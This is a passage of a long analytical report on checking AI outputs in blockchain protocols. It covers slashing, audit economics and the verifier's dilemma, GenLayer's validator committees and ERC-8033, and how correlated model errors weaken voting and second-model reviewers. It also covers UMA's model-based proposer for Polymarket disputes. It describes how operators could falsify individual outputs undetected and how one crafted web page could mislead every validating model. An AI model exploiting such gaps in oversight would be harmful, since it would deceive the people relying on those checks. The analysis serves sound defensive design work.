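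The suspicion score depends on the statistical traces that a cheaper model leaves when an operator substitutes it for the right one. In tests with Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, all nine substitutions left such traces. But an operator who runs the right model and falsifies one answer in 100,000 leaves almost no traces.

### When one output controls a large sum

That single false answer may be worth far more than the computing cost it saves. If it lets the operator redirect a $1 million transfer, Δ is $1 million.

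| Gain from one false output | Audit probability | Share of stake taken | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1% | 20% | $5 |
| $1 million | 1% | 20% | $500 million |
| $1 million | 100% | 20% | $5 million |
| $1 million | 100% | 100% | $1 million |

An operator that can read the request knows which output controls the million dollars. It can answer every other query honestly and cheat only on that one, so audits of the other queries don't catch the cheating. Re-running this output might cost a few cents, and doing so every time cuts the required stake by a factor of a hundred.

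A protocol can therefore set the audit probability *c* according to the value *V* that an output controls, with *c* ≥ *V*/(α*S*). With a stake *S* of $5 million and a slash α of 20%, a cheater who is caught loses $1 million. An output that controls $10,000 then needs a 1% chance of an audit, and one that controls $100,000 needs 10%. At $1 million the protocol has to audit every time, and above that even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating.

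These figures assume that the operator keeps the gain even if an audit exposes the cheat. Alves and colleagues use a formula in which it doesn't. With π as the probability of a challenge, *G* as the most the operator could gain by dishonesty, and *P* as the amount slashed, cheating loses money on average if

(1 − π)*G* − π*P* < 0

They conclude that cheating is unprofitable at "any reasonable challenge probability", but that depends on the gain from cheating, *G*. At a challenge probability (π) of 1%, the slash must exceed 99 times the gain, or $99 million for the transfer. If every such output is re-run before the money moves, and the re-run misses one false output in a hundred, a slash of about $10,100 is enough. The re-run then protects the money by stopping the payment, and the penalty only has to discourage attempts that the re-run might miss.

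Challenges can come from owners as well as from random audits. An owner who sees a million dollars go to a stranger will probably demand a re-run, so the real chance of a challenge can be much higher than 1%. This helps only if someone notices the loss before the challenge window closes.

A stake also has to cover everything its owner could steal before the first penalty. An operator handling ten transfers of $1 million each in that time could falsify all ten. On EigenLayer, the same ETH can back several services, so the possible gains from cheating add up, but the operator can lose the stake only once. Alves and colleagues point to EigenLayer's millions of staked ETH as security, but a cheating operator risks only the ETH it has pledged itself.

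### Why verifiers may not check

All these calculations take the audit probability as given, but somebody has to do the audits. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the problem this creates, called the *verifier's dilemma*. If the penalties work, no rational operator cheats. When checking costs money, a verifier then does best by reporting "success" without checking. Once verifiers stop checking, the penalties no longer work. The paper proves that if verifiers report only success or failure, no payment rule can create a stable situation in which operators and verifiers are always honest.

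*opML* (2024) calculates when checking pays. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for exposing a cheat, and *L* the verifier's own loss if a false output stands. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of cheating is at least

*k*/(*R* + *L*)

If a check costs one cent, catching a false output earns a dollar, and the verifier has nothing else to lose, the verifier gains from checking only when the chance of a false output is above 1%. A verifier who expects an operator to falsify one output in 200 therefore has no financial reason to check. A larger reward lowers this threshold but cannot remove it because, as *It Takes Two* (2024) notes, no bounded reward can cover the cost of checking once cheating is rare enough.

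Raising the stake may not reduce cheating either. In this game's equilibrium, verifiers check just often enough for cheating to break even, so if the penalty doubles, they can check half as often. The operator cheats just often enough for checking to break even, so the rate of cheating stays at *k*/(*R* + *L*) unless the larger penalty also increases the verifiers' reward.

One remedy is to pay verifiers to check, whatever they find. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed changing Ethereum's consensus rules to give nodes a reason to check. Alves and colleagues suggest using customers' fees to fund small bounties for light audits. A protocol could also plant false outputs, so that a verifier who approves everything eventually gets caught.

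Paying verifiers for their work requires evidence that they did it, such as the internal values that VeriLLM's verifiers have to reveal. The impossibility result doesn't cover these verifiers, because they report more than success or failure. VeriLLM also gives checking jobs the same format as ordinary ones, so that a node can't recognise the checks and skip them.

*It Takes Two* adapts *peer prediction* to this problem. The method pays verifiers according to how their reports relate to those of other verifiers. Some common payment formulas fail when cheating is extremely rare, so the method needs special versions for that case. Another risk is that verifiers agree in advance on the same false report.

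The natural verifier for a single payment is the person whose money is at stake. If that person could lose $80 and a check costs one cent, checking breaks even when one output in 8,000 is false. A contract that holds thousands of people's money is less well defended, because each of them can hope that somebody else will check.

### Punishing the operator and repaying the victim

Suppose a false output sends the owner's $1 million to a thief, a challenge succeeds, and the operator loses $1 million of its stake. In EigenAI's design, challengers and verifiers receive part of that stake, the protocol may burn the rest or put it in its treasury, and the owner receives nothing.

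Deterrence and compensation also require different amounts. A deterrent has to exceed the cheat's expected gain, while compensation has to match the victim's loss. In the Lobstar Wilde transfer, the gain was roughly $40,000 and the paper loss roughly $441,000. If a dishonest operator had caused that transfer in order to sell the tokens, a $50,000 fine that was certain to be imposed would have removed the profit but covered only about a ninth of the paper loss.

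If a protocol pays slashed money to victims, an operator could pose as its own customer, falsify an output, and receive the fine back as compensation. Likewise, if half the fine goes to the challenger as a reward, an operator who challenges itself through a second account loses only half as much. Burning part of every fine limits how much an operator can recover, but leaves less for victims. A separate insurance fund could compensate them without weakening the fine, although it would need a way to distinguish real losses from staged ones.

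### Honest operators with wrong answers

When the named model misreads Ash's 80-dollar invoice as 800 dollars, re-runs produce the same error, so an operator who ran the model honestly can expect no penalty, however large the stake. Slashing for unfaithful inference therefore does nothing to prevent this kind of hallucinated action.

A protocol could instead slash the operator's deposit for wrong answers. If a model is wrong at rate *e* and a judge catches every error, each answer costs the operator *e* times the fine on average. With one error in a thousand and a fine of $1 million, that is $1,000 per answer. The operator would have to add this to its price, much as an insurer charges a premium, or refuse difficult questions. If the operator chooses the model, the fine also gives the operator a reason to choose a more accurate one. A given model will make the same mistakes as before, since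 it has no money at stake.

If the customer names the model, the two kinds of fines conflict. An operator who notices that the model's answer of 800 should be 80 can pass it on and be fined for a wrong answer, or correct it and be fined for unfaithful inference. The protocol would have to drop one of the fines or let the operator decline the job.

Fines for wrong answers also need a judge of the facts. If the question is who won an election, an operator would earn the most by predicting the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict is true. For Ash's invoice, ordinary code could be the judge if the amount is in a form it can read. But if code can detect that 800 doesn't match 80, it can also block the payment, which protects the owner better than a fine afterwards.

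## Agreement among several models

Ordinary code can check a payment against an invoice, but it cannot read the news and work out who won an election. Some protocols put questions like that to several models and act on the majority's answer. The members of such a *model committee* are in *agreement* when enough of them give answers that a fixed rule counts as the same. The rule compares the answers only with one another, so the members can agree on something false.

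The members of a model committee may each use a different model, whereas the verifiers that catch a cheating operator re-run one named model. A mismatch within a committee may therefore mean only that two models differ. If five members report in Alice's betting market that candidate A won, the votes don't show which models the operators used, or whether they ran a model at all.

### GenLayer

GenLayer is a blockchain built around model committees. Its contracts can fetch web pages and put questions to language models. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes the process, which would settle Alice's market as follows:

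1. The contract asks who won. The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader fetches a news page, has its model extract the winner, and publishes the result.
3. Each of the other validators fetches the page again, runs its own model, and compares its result with the leader's.
4. The validators vote blind. Each one commits to its vote in encrypted form, and nobody reveals a vote until all have committed.
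5. If a majority accepts the leader's result, it stands provisionally. If not, another validator becomes leader and tries again. If the validators still cannot agree, the transaction changes nothing in the contract.
6. For a limited time, anyone can post a bond and appeal.

An appeal normally raises the number of validators from five to eleven, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Execution Agreeing on the Unagreeable*. The new validators first vote on whether to reopen the case. If they vote to reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and everyone votes on it. Further appeals can bring in the whole network, and the last round is binding. Appellants earn a reward if they succeed and lose their bond if they fail. GenLayer claims that most cases take less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

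The contract's developer decides which answers count as the same. GenLayer calls this the *equivalence principle*, and GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* offers several versions:

| Rule | What each validator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeats the task and requires an identical result | The score and winner of a match, in a fixed format |
| Selected fields | Repeats the task and compares only the decision | The same winner, with any explanation |
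| Numerical tolerance | Repeats the task and allows a set difference | Prices within 2% |
| Comparison by a model | Repeats the task, then asks a model whether the two answers are equivalent | Two reports that must name the same outcome |
| Judgement against the source | Reads the source and checks the leader's answer against set criteria | A summary that may not add anything to the article |

A loose rule lets the leader cheat, because the contract stores the leader's version. If the validators find a price of $2,000 per ETH, the leader can report $2,040 and still pass the 2% test. A contract using that price would misvalue 500 ETH by $20,000. The rule's wording also matters. In GenLayer's example, an insurance contract treats "there is a hurricane" and "a hurricane is making landfall" as equivalent, although the policy may pay only for landfall.

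The documentation warns developers against validators that check only the form of an answer, such as whether it names one of the candidates. Such validators would pass any well-formed answer, even a false one. A developer can also switch off the comparison to save gas, but then the leader's model alone determines the result.

GenLayer has been developing the system on test networks. Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026) reported the start of the Bradbury network in March 2026. Validators on Bradbury choose and tune their own models, whereas on the earlier Asimov network GenLayer subsidised their access to models. GenLayer planned one more test network, Clarke, and a final round of security audits before the main network. In June, Stakely, a company that runs validators, joined a new group of validators to help test and expand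 the network.

### A council with a judge

*ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes a standard way for contracts to consult a council of agents. Someone posts a question and sets the reward, the number of agents and a deadline. Any agent can take a place by depositing a bond and committing to a hash of its answer. The agents then reveal their answers, and the draft recommends going ahead only if more than half of the agents reveal. A judge agent, preferably drawn at random from a separate pool, writes the final answer and names the winners. The winners share the reward and recover their bonds, and the others forfeit theirs.

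The abstract of Ethereum's *ERC-8033* describes the winners as the agents that answered correctly, but the detailed rules define them as the majority, so an agent that is right when most others are wrong loses its bond. Someone may also be able to buy a majority. If the council has five places, anyone who fills three of them controls the majority and gets all three bonds back. The draft relies on bonds, random judges and optional reputation scores to prevent collusion, but a bond does not deter an agent that expects to win. A losing agent can ask a second judge to reconsider only if its council has adopted the optional dispute procedure.

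The proposal was still a draft in February 2026, which is normal in this field. Xia and colleagues count 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents, two of which are final.

Chainlink has tried model committees on a narrower task, in which several models extract the details of corporate actions, such as dividends, from company announcements. The consensus rate in such a trial is the share of details on which the models match. Measuring accuracy also requires comparing the matching details with the company's own record. This task suits a committee better than an open question does because the announcement contains the answer.

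### The jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several models is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. An odd number *M* of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

*P* = Σ (*M* choose *k*) · *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

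where *k*, the number of correct votes, runs from (*M* + 1)/2 to *M*. *P* rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. GenLayer cites the theorem in its documentation as a reason to expect a correct answer from its validators.

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, a 2025 essay on the theory behind GenLayer, is more careful. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025) allows for a share α of malicious validators and requires

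*p* ≥ 1/(2(1 − α))

The condition follows if malicious validators always vote for the wrong answer. A randomly drawn vote is then right with probability (1 − α)*p*, which has to be at least one half. With 10% malicious validators, *p* must be at least 0.556, and with 30% it must be at least 0.714. At these values the committee is no better than a coin toss, and slightly above them it needs many members to do much better. If α is 30% and *p* is 0.8, a random vote is right 56% of the time and a committee of five is right 61% of the time.

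Solving the condition for α gives the malicious share that a large committee can tolerate, 1 − 1/(2*p*). That is 37.5% if honest validators are right with probability 0.8, but only 9% if they are right with probability 0.55. According to the essay, an attacker would need more than half of the total stake, as on other proof-of-stake networks. On a hard question an attacker needs much less, because some honest validators will vote for the wrong answer by mistake.

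The essay also defines *p* unusually, as the probability that a validator votes with the eventual majority of a very large group. Its author acknowledges that the vote therefore converges on the validators' majority view, which may not be true. Among honest validators facing a yes-or-no question, this *p* cannot be below one half, because the eventual majority is by definition the side that more of them take. Under this definition, the theorem guarantees only that a larger committee is more likely to give the answer the whole network would give.

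### Independent votes on hard questions

According to the essay, two validators running the same model cast independent votes if they use separate random seeds, just as two rolls of the same loaded die are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) confirms this for any one question, provided the model, prompt and settings stay fixed. The temperature also has to be above zero, or the seed makes no difference. But *p* varies from question to question, and where it is below one half, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

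Suppose a model is right with probability 0.8 on four fifths of all questions and 0.3 on the rest, so 0.7 on average. The table shows how often a majority of independent votes would be right.

| Votes | Easier questions (*p* = 0.8) | Harder questions (*p* = 0.3) | All questions | If every question had *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% | 84% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% | 81% | 92% |
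| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Adding votes makes a committee more likely to get the easier questions right and the harder ones wrong, so its overall accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%. A tester who knew only the average of 0.7 would greatly overestimate the accuracy of a large committee.

The same example shows why votes can be independent on each question and still tend to be wrong together. Across all questions, the variance of *p* is 0.8 · 0.1² + 0.2 · 0.4² = 0.04. Dividing this by 0.7 · 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.19 between the errors of any two votes. The seeds can't remove this correlation, because it comes from the questions.

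Nor does the way the votes split reveal which questions are hard. Five votes split four to one equally often at *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.7, as Sasahara and colleagues' formulas imply. If every question had the same *p*, an answer with a lead of *d* votes would be right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

At *p* = 0.7, a three-to-two vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single vote, while a unanimous vote of five is right 98.6% of the time. With the mixture of questions in the table, a unanimous vote of five is right only 89% of the time, and a contract that required one would act on just 30% of questions.

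The essay acknowledges that shared bias is a separate problem and proposes variety among validators as the remedy. One validator's prompt might ask for a sceptical lawyer's view, and another's for an investigative journalist's. Validators can also run different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as the truth. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, *k* models are worth about

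*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18. Adding any number of similar models would not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs. In a simulation that kept each model's error pattern but made the votes independent, it was right on about 94%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of correlated votes, which treats the number of correct votes as normally distributed:

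*P* ≈ Φ((*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*))

*N* is the effective number of votes, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Kohli's models had an average accuracy of 67.5%. With *N* = 2.18, the formula gives 71%, close to the actual result. The formula is a rough approximation for so few votes, and it assumes two possible answers, while Kohli's test had three.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). If the models had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority answer was right for only 63.1% of the pairs on which the models disagreed.

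Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and raising the temperature to 0.5 did little to create variety, leaving the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies also did little. A panel with one model per company was worth 1.93 votes, and the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Kohli did not test the part of GenLayer's plan that uses prompts to assign roles, such as the sceptical lawyer.

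Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the test deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Questions of law have a clearer answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority could not pick it out:

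| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set of sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because nobody knows which model is best without an answer key. Kohli's majority vote scored 72.0%, while the average member scored 67.5%. Voting can also beat every member, as in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), where a majority vote correctly classified speakers at city council meetings 87.7% of the time. A developer who has test questions similar to the real ones should therefore measure both voting and the individual models. Without such questions, voting is a reasonable protection against picking a bad model.

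Forecasting is less promising. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes all sensible forecasts wrong at once, but this doesn't apply when models answer a contract's question about something that has already happened.

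### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the largest samples. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

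Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The statistical model for the first leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity.

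Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a committee of them may still be wrong less often than a committee of weaker ones. The higher similarity mainly reduces how much each extra member helps. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these measurements. If the trend has continued, today's models share an even larger proportion of their remaining mistakes, but only a new test could confirm that.

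### A second model as reviewer

Many agent developers have a second model review the first one's decision, which creates a committee of two that acts only when both agree. Suppose each model gets 5% of payments wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of payments. If they also chose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, about 0.08% of payments would be wrong and still pass.

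Suppose the reviewer is wrong on half of the payments that the first model gets wrong, and that the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. (The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but the half is an assumption.) The reviewer catches 3.5 of the first model's 5 errors and lets 1.5 pass. It also blocks 2.5 good payments through separate mistakes. This cuts the losses by 70%, which may be well worth the cost of a second model call, but about 18 times as many errors pass as would if the two models' errors were independent.

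Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

A reviewer is more useful if it works out its own answer before it sees the first model's. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which models switched from correct answers to a wrong one after being shown a simulated group of peers who agreed on it. Different information may help even more than a different model. A reviewer with the same input as Lobstar Wilde would also have missed the tokens already in the wallet, while a simpler model with the wallet's full history could have found them.

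### Inputs that mislead every validator

Validators that fetch the same web page all receive the same errors. If the page names the wrong winner, even honest validators with excellent models will agree on the wrong winner. Someone could also write a page to mislead models, and that one page would reach the whole committee.

GenLayer filters inputs and varies the prompts between transactions, so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the models will receive. The company claims that with diverse models, the chance of misleading several at once "drops dramatically". *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* calls a universal attack computationally infeasible, but it supports this with an argument and no measurements. There is evidence that models from different companies share many ordinary mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that they would resist deception independently. Requiring several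 unrelated sources would help against a single bad page, whichever models the validators use.

### Penalties for minority votes

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* describes slashing validators who dissent, and ERC-8033 takes the bonds of agents outside the majority. Such penalties pay a validator to predict the other votes. Suppose a vote with the majority earns $1 and a vote against it costs $2. A validator is 90% sure that candidate B won, but expects the majority to choose A with probability 0.8:

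- Voting for A brings in 0.8 · $1 − 0.2 · $2 = $0.40 on average.
- Voting for B brings in 0.2 · $1 − 0.8 · $2 = −$1.40.

Neither calculation includes the 90%. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a contest of this kind, in which competitors win by picking the faces that most others will pick.

According to the essay, blind voting leaves the truth as the only practical way to coordinate. If strangers have to match one another's votes on whether a dog in a photo is black, and they cannot communicate, their best strategy is to look at the photo. This is convincing when the photo is clear, because each voter can expect the others to get it right. It is less convincing when a mistake is widespread and predictable, because a validator can then run the most popular model and vote for its output, even if a better model gives a different answer.

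In GenLayer, the validators also know the leader's proposal before they vote, since they must compare their own results with it. This brings back the verifier's dilemma, because if leaders are usually right, a validator that approves every proposal without checking it will usually be in the majority, even with blind voting.

The penalties may also make the models more alike over time. A validator with an unusual but more accurate model would lose money on the questions where that model helps the network most, so its operator would earn more by switching to the model everyone else uses.

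Appeals are a good defence against randomly selecting a committee with a malicious majority. If 30% of a large network is malicious, a random committee of five has a malicious majority 16% of the time, and a committee of eleven 8% of the time. Collusion that succeeds in the small committee will probably fail in the larger one. A penalised dissenter may also recover the penalty on appeal if the larger committee agrees with them.

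Appeals do much less to correct mistakes that the models share. On the harder questions in the earlier example, the majority is wrong 84% of the time with five votes and 92% with eleven, so somebody who appeals a wrong answer will probably lose both the appeal and the bond. An appeal has a better chance if it brings in new evidence or a different kind of judge, such as human voters.

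## Oracles that accept an answer unless someone disputes it

Human voters already make the final decision on disputes in one widely used kind of oracle, the *optimistic oracle*. A proposer answers a factual question and posts a deposit, called a bond. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can dispute it within a fixed period by posting a bond too. If nobody does, the contract treats the answer as true. If somebody does, the question can go to a vote, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

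The procedure resembles the challenge window for a model's output, but re-running a computation can't settle a dispute about an election or a peace negotiation. The voters have to read evidence and interpret the question, and the contract pays out on their verdict even if it is wrong.

### How UMA settles a Polymarket question

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 9 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 9%. For most questions Polymarket relies on the optimistic oracle of UMA, a separate protocol with its own token. Polymarket describes the process in its documentation:

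1. A proposer picks an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. Without a dispute, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If nobody disputes that one, it stands without a vote.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. They debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

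Votes count in proportion to staked tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that the vote is blind, as in GenLayer, and that incorrect voters lose stake, which in practice means voters on the losing side. Besides yes and no, voters can choose an even split or "too early". A "too early" result rejects even a true answer if it was proposed too soon, as happened to an accurate proposal on a NASCAR race described in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*.

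Votes are rare. UMA (2025) reported in *UMA's AI Experiment* that 98.2% of answers pass without a dispute, that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, and that only 0.4% of answers are challenged on accuracy. But an answer can also pass because nobody checked it, which is another case of the verifier's dilemma. According to CryptoSlate, a baseball market paid out on the wrong team in July 2025, and UMA attributed the error to a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute.

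The bond affects who checks answers. The contract-auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2023) notes that the winner of a dispute receives part of the loser's bond. If that part is half, a disputer with no other interest gains $375 by winning and loses the $750 bond by losing, so disputing is profitable on average only when the chance of winning is above two thirds. For a trader whose tokens will pay $10,000 if the dispute succeeds, the threshold is 6.7%. Large traders therefore have a strong reason to dispute false answers and nearly as strong a reason to dispute true ones.

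### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, people bet in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. The market resolved to "yes". According to Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet*, the rules required official confirmation from both governments. If so, the right verdict on 25 March was "too early", because a deal could still have come in the last week of the month.

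Many users blamed a "whale", a holder of a very large number of UMA tokens. Coinlive reports that one holder cast 5 million votes, 25% of the total, through several accounts, and says this effectively controlled the result. But a quarter of the votes cannot win alone. Of the remaining 15 million or so votes, a third also had to be for "yes" if a simple majority decides, or 56% under a two-thirds rule. These voters' reasons are not clear from the vote totals. Some may have held "yes" tokens or read the rules loosely, and others may have expected the whale to win and voted the same way to avoid the penalty for losing.

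Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but denied a "market failure" that would justify refunds, CoinDesk reported. It promised clearer rules. In August 2025, UMA introduced a whitelist of who may propose answers for Polymarket, which it said would reduce premature and low-quality proposals while leaving disputes open to everyone. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. A later audit by OpenZeppelin covers a version in which an approved party opens each request and chooses the bond and dispute period within a set range, so a larger market could have a larger bond. None of these changes addresses the concentration of votes, which was the problem in March.

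Disputes about the verdicts have continued. One market of over $200 million was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Voters decided on "no", although he had worn a dark jacket and trousers that the BBC and other outlets called a suit. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote* describes a $16 million market on the declassification of UFO files that resolved to "yes" before anyone had released a document. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counts as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. A lawsuit, filed by July, alleges that the process is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

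Voters may also bet on the markets they judge. According to *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* (Miller, 2026), almost 20% of voters have a financial tie to the outcome. The figure is secondhand, but the process described above does not exclude such voters.

### UMA's model-based proposer

UMA has tried using language models as proposers, whose mistakes can still be disputed. Its first prototype, built around mid-2024, searched the web and was right about 60% of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). It mainly had trouble fetching reliable, up-to-date information.

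In its successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, a router sends open questions to a solver that searches the web, and questions about prices or scores to a solver that writes code to query the source directly. An overseer then looks for signs of hallucination, compares the answer with the market's price, and can send the question back for another attempt. In June 2025 the bot was publishing its answers on X but not yet posting them to the oracle.

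After more than 3,000 markets, UMA reported that the bot was about 78% accurate, or 95% excluding the "too early" and evenly split cases. The gap seems to come mostly from caution, since UMA attributes it to the bot's reluctance to make claims it cannot defend. If the bot held back in every excluded case, it answered 82% of the markets (0.78/0.95) and got about 4% of all markets wrong. That error rate would be tolerable for a proposer that people check, but it is still ten times the share of human proposals challenged on accuracy (0.4%). The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it leaves out their undisputed errors.

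### How well models match final results

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested a system on 1,660 Polymarket markets, each with over $100,000 in trades. Kota reports that the system, which used GPT-4o, matched the final result 89.3% of the time. Kota also points out that heavily traded markets get a lot of press coverage, and that some of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

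Kota's own test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange whose staff decide outcomes. All the markets closed after 1 May 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the results in training. A search engine supplied up to ten sources per question, the same ones for all three models. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a third listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its tables. The best single model answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, a majority vote 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence 83.4%. Three independent models of this quality would have reached about 91%. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.60, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes by the formula used earlier for committees.

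| Kind of question | UMA's bot | Chainlink | Kota, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.3%, together with asset prices | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Cryptocurrency | | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Politics | | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Whether someone says a given word | 72% | | 80.8% |
| Companies | | | 58.0% |

A program that always answered "no" would have been right on 59% of Kota's questions overall, so the result for companies is poor. The low score for cryptocurrency is probably due more to the sources than to the models' reasoning. UMA's bot gets the price from an exchange, while Kota's models had to find it in search results. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of US shares, would pass a certain level by the end of 2025. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered "no" because no source confirmed it, and "insufficient evidence" was not an available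 answer.

Newer models may read sources better, but they still couldn't use a page that the search never found. In another case, ten articles about the hosts of a television season left out one host, and all three models concluded that he had not appeared.

The majority answer was right 88.3% of the time when all three models agreed and 57.8% of the time when they split. On the 47% of questions where the models agreed and their average stated confidence was in the upper half, accuracy was 97.9%. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The confidence cut-off came from the same questions used to measure its success, so accuracy on new questions may be lower. Twelve of the confident, unanimous answers were wrong, and more than half of the majority's errors came from unanimous votes.

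Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy fell to 76.1%. The paper attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to accept their wrong answers, but its counts don't support this. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the drop must have come from the first round, before any model had seen another's reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain why accuracy was lower in that round than in the separate test.

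### Agreement on disputed markets

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that had at least one dispute and later reached a final result. Each model decided each market three times, using only information from before UMA's decision, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4% and the search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets.

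Many of the disputed questions may have been easy, so DeepSeek's match rate near 90% may overstate how well it handles hard ones. The typical sequence that Wen and colleagues describe is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's rules, such a market never reaches a vote. If the first proposal came too early, the answer may have been obvious by the time of the second. Suppose 80% of the 259 disputes were about timing, as UMA's general figure suggests, and DeepSeek matched 97% of those. It would then have matched only 60% of the rest to reach its overall score. This is only an illustration, because the study doesn't report the two groups separately.

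The study also relied on instructions to keep later information out of the search, and a model could have come across the result anyway.

Models are also scored on whether they agree with the voters, who can be wrong. In a market like the one on minerals, a model that correctly answered "too early" would lose a point. If 5% of final results are wrong, a model that matches 89.6% of yes-or-no results could be right in as few as 84.6% of cases or as many as 94.6%. In June 2025, three months after the minerals vote, UMA wrote that its voters "always converge on the truth". A better test would have independent experts judge the disputed markets without knowing the verdict.

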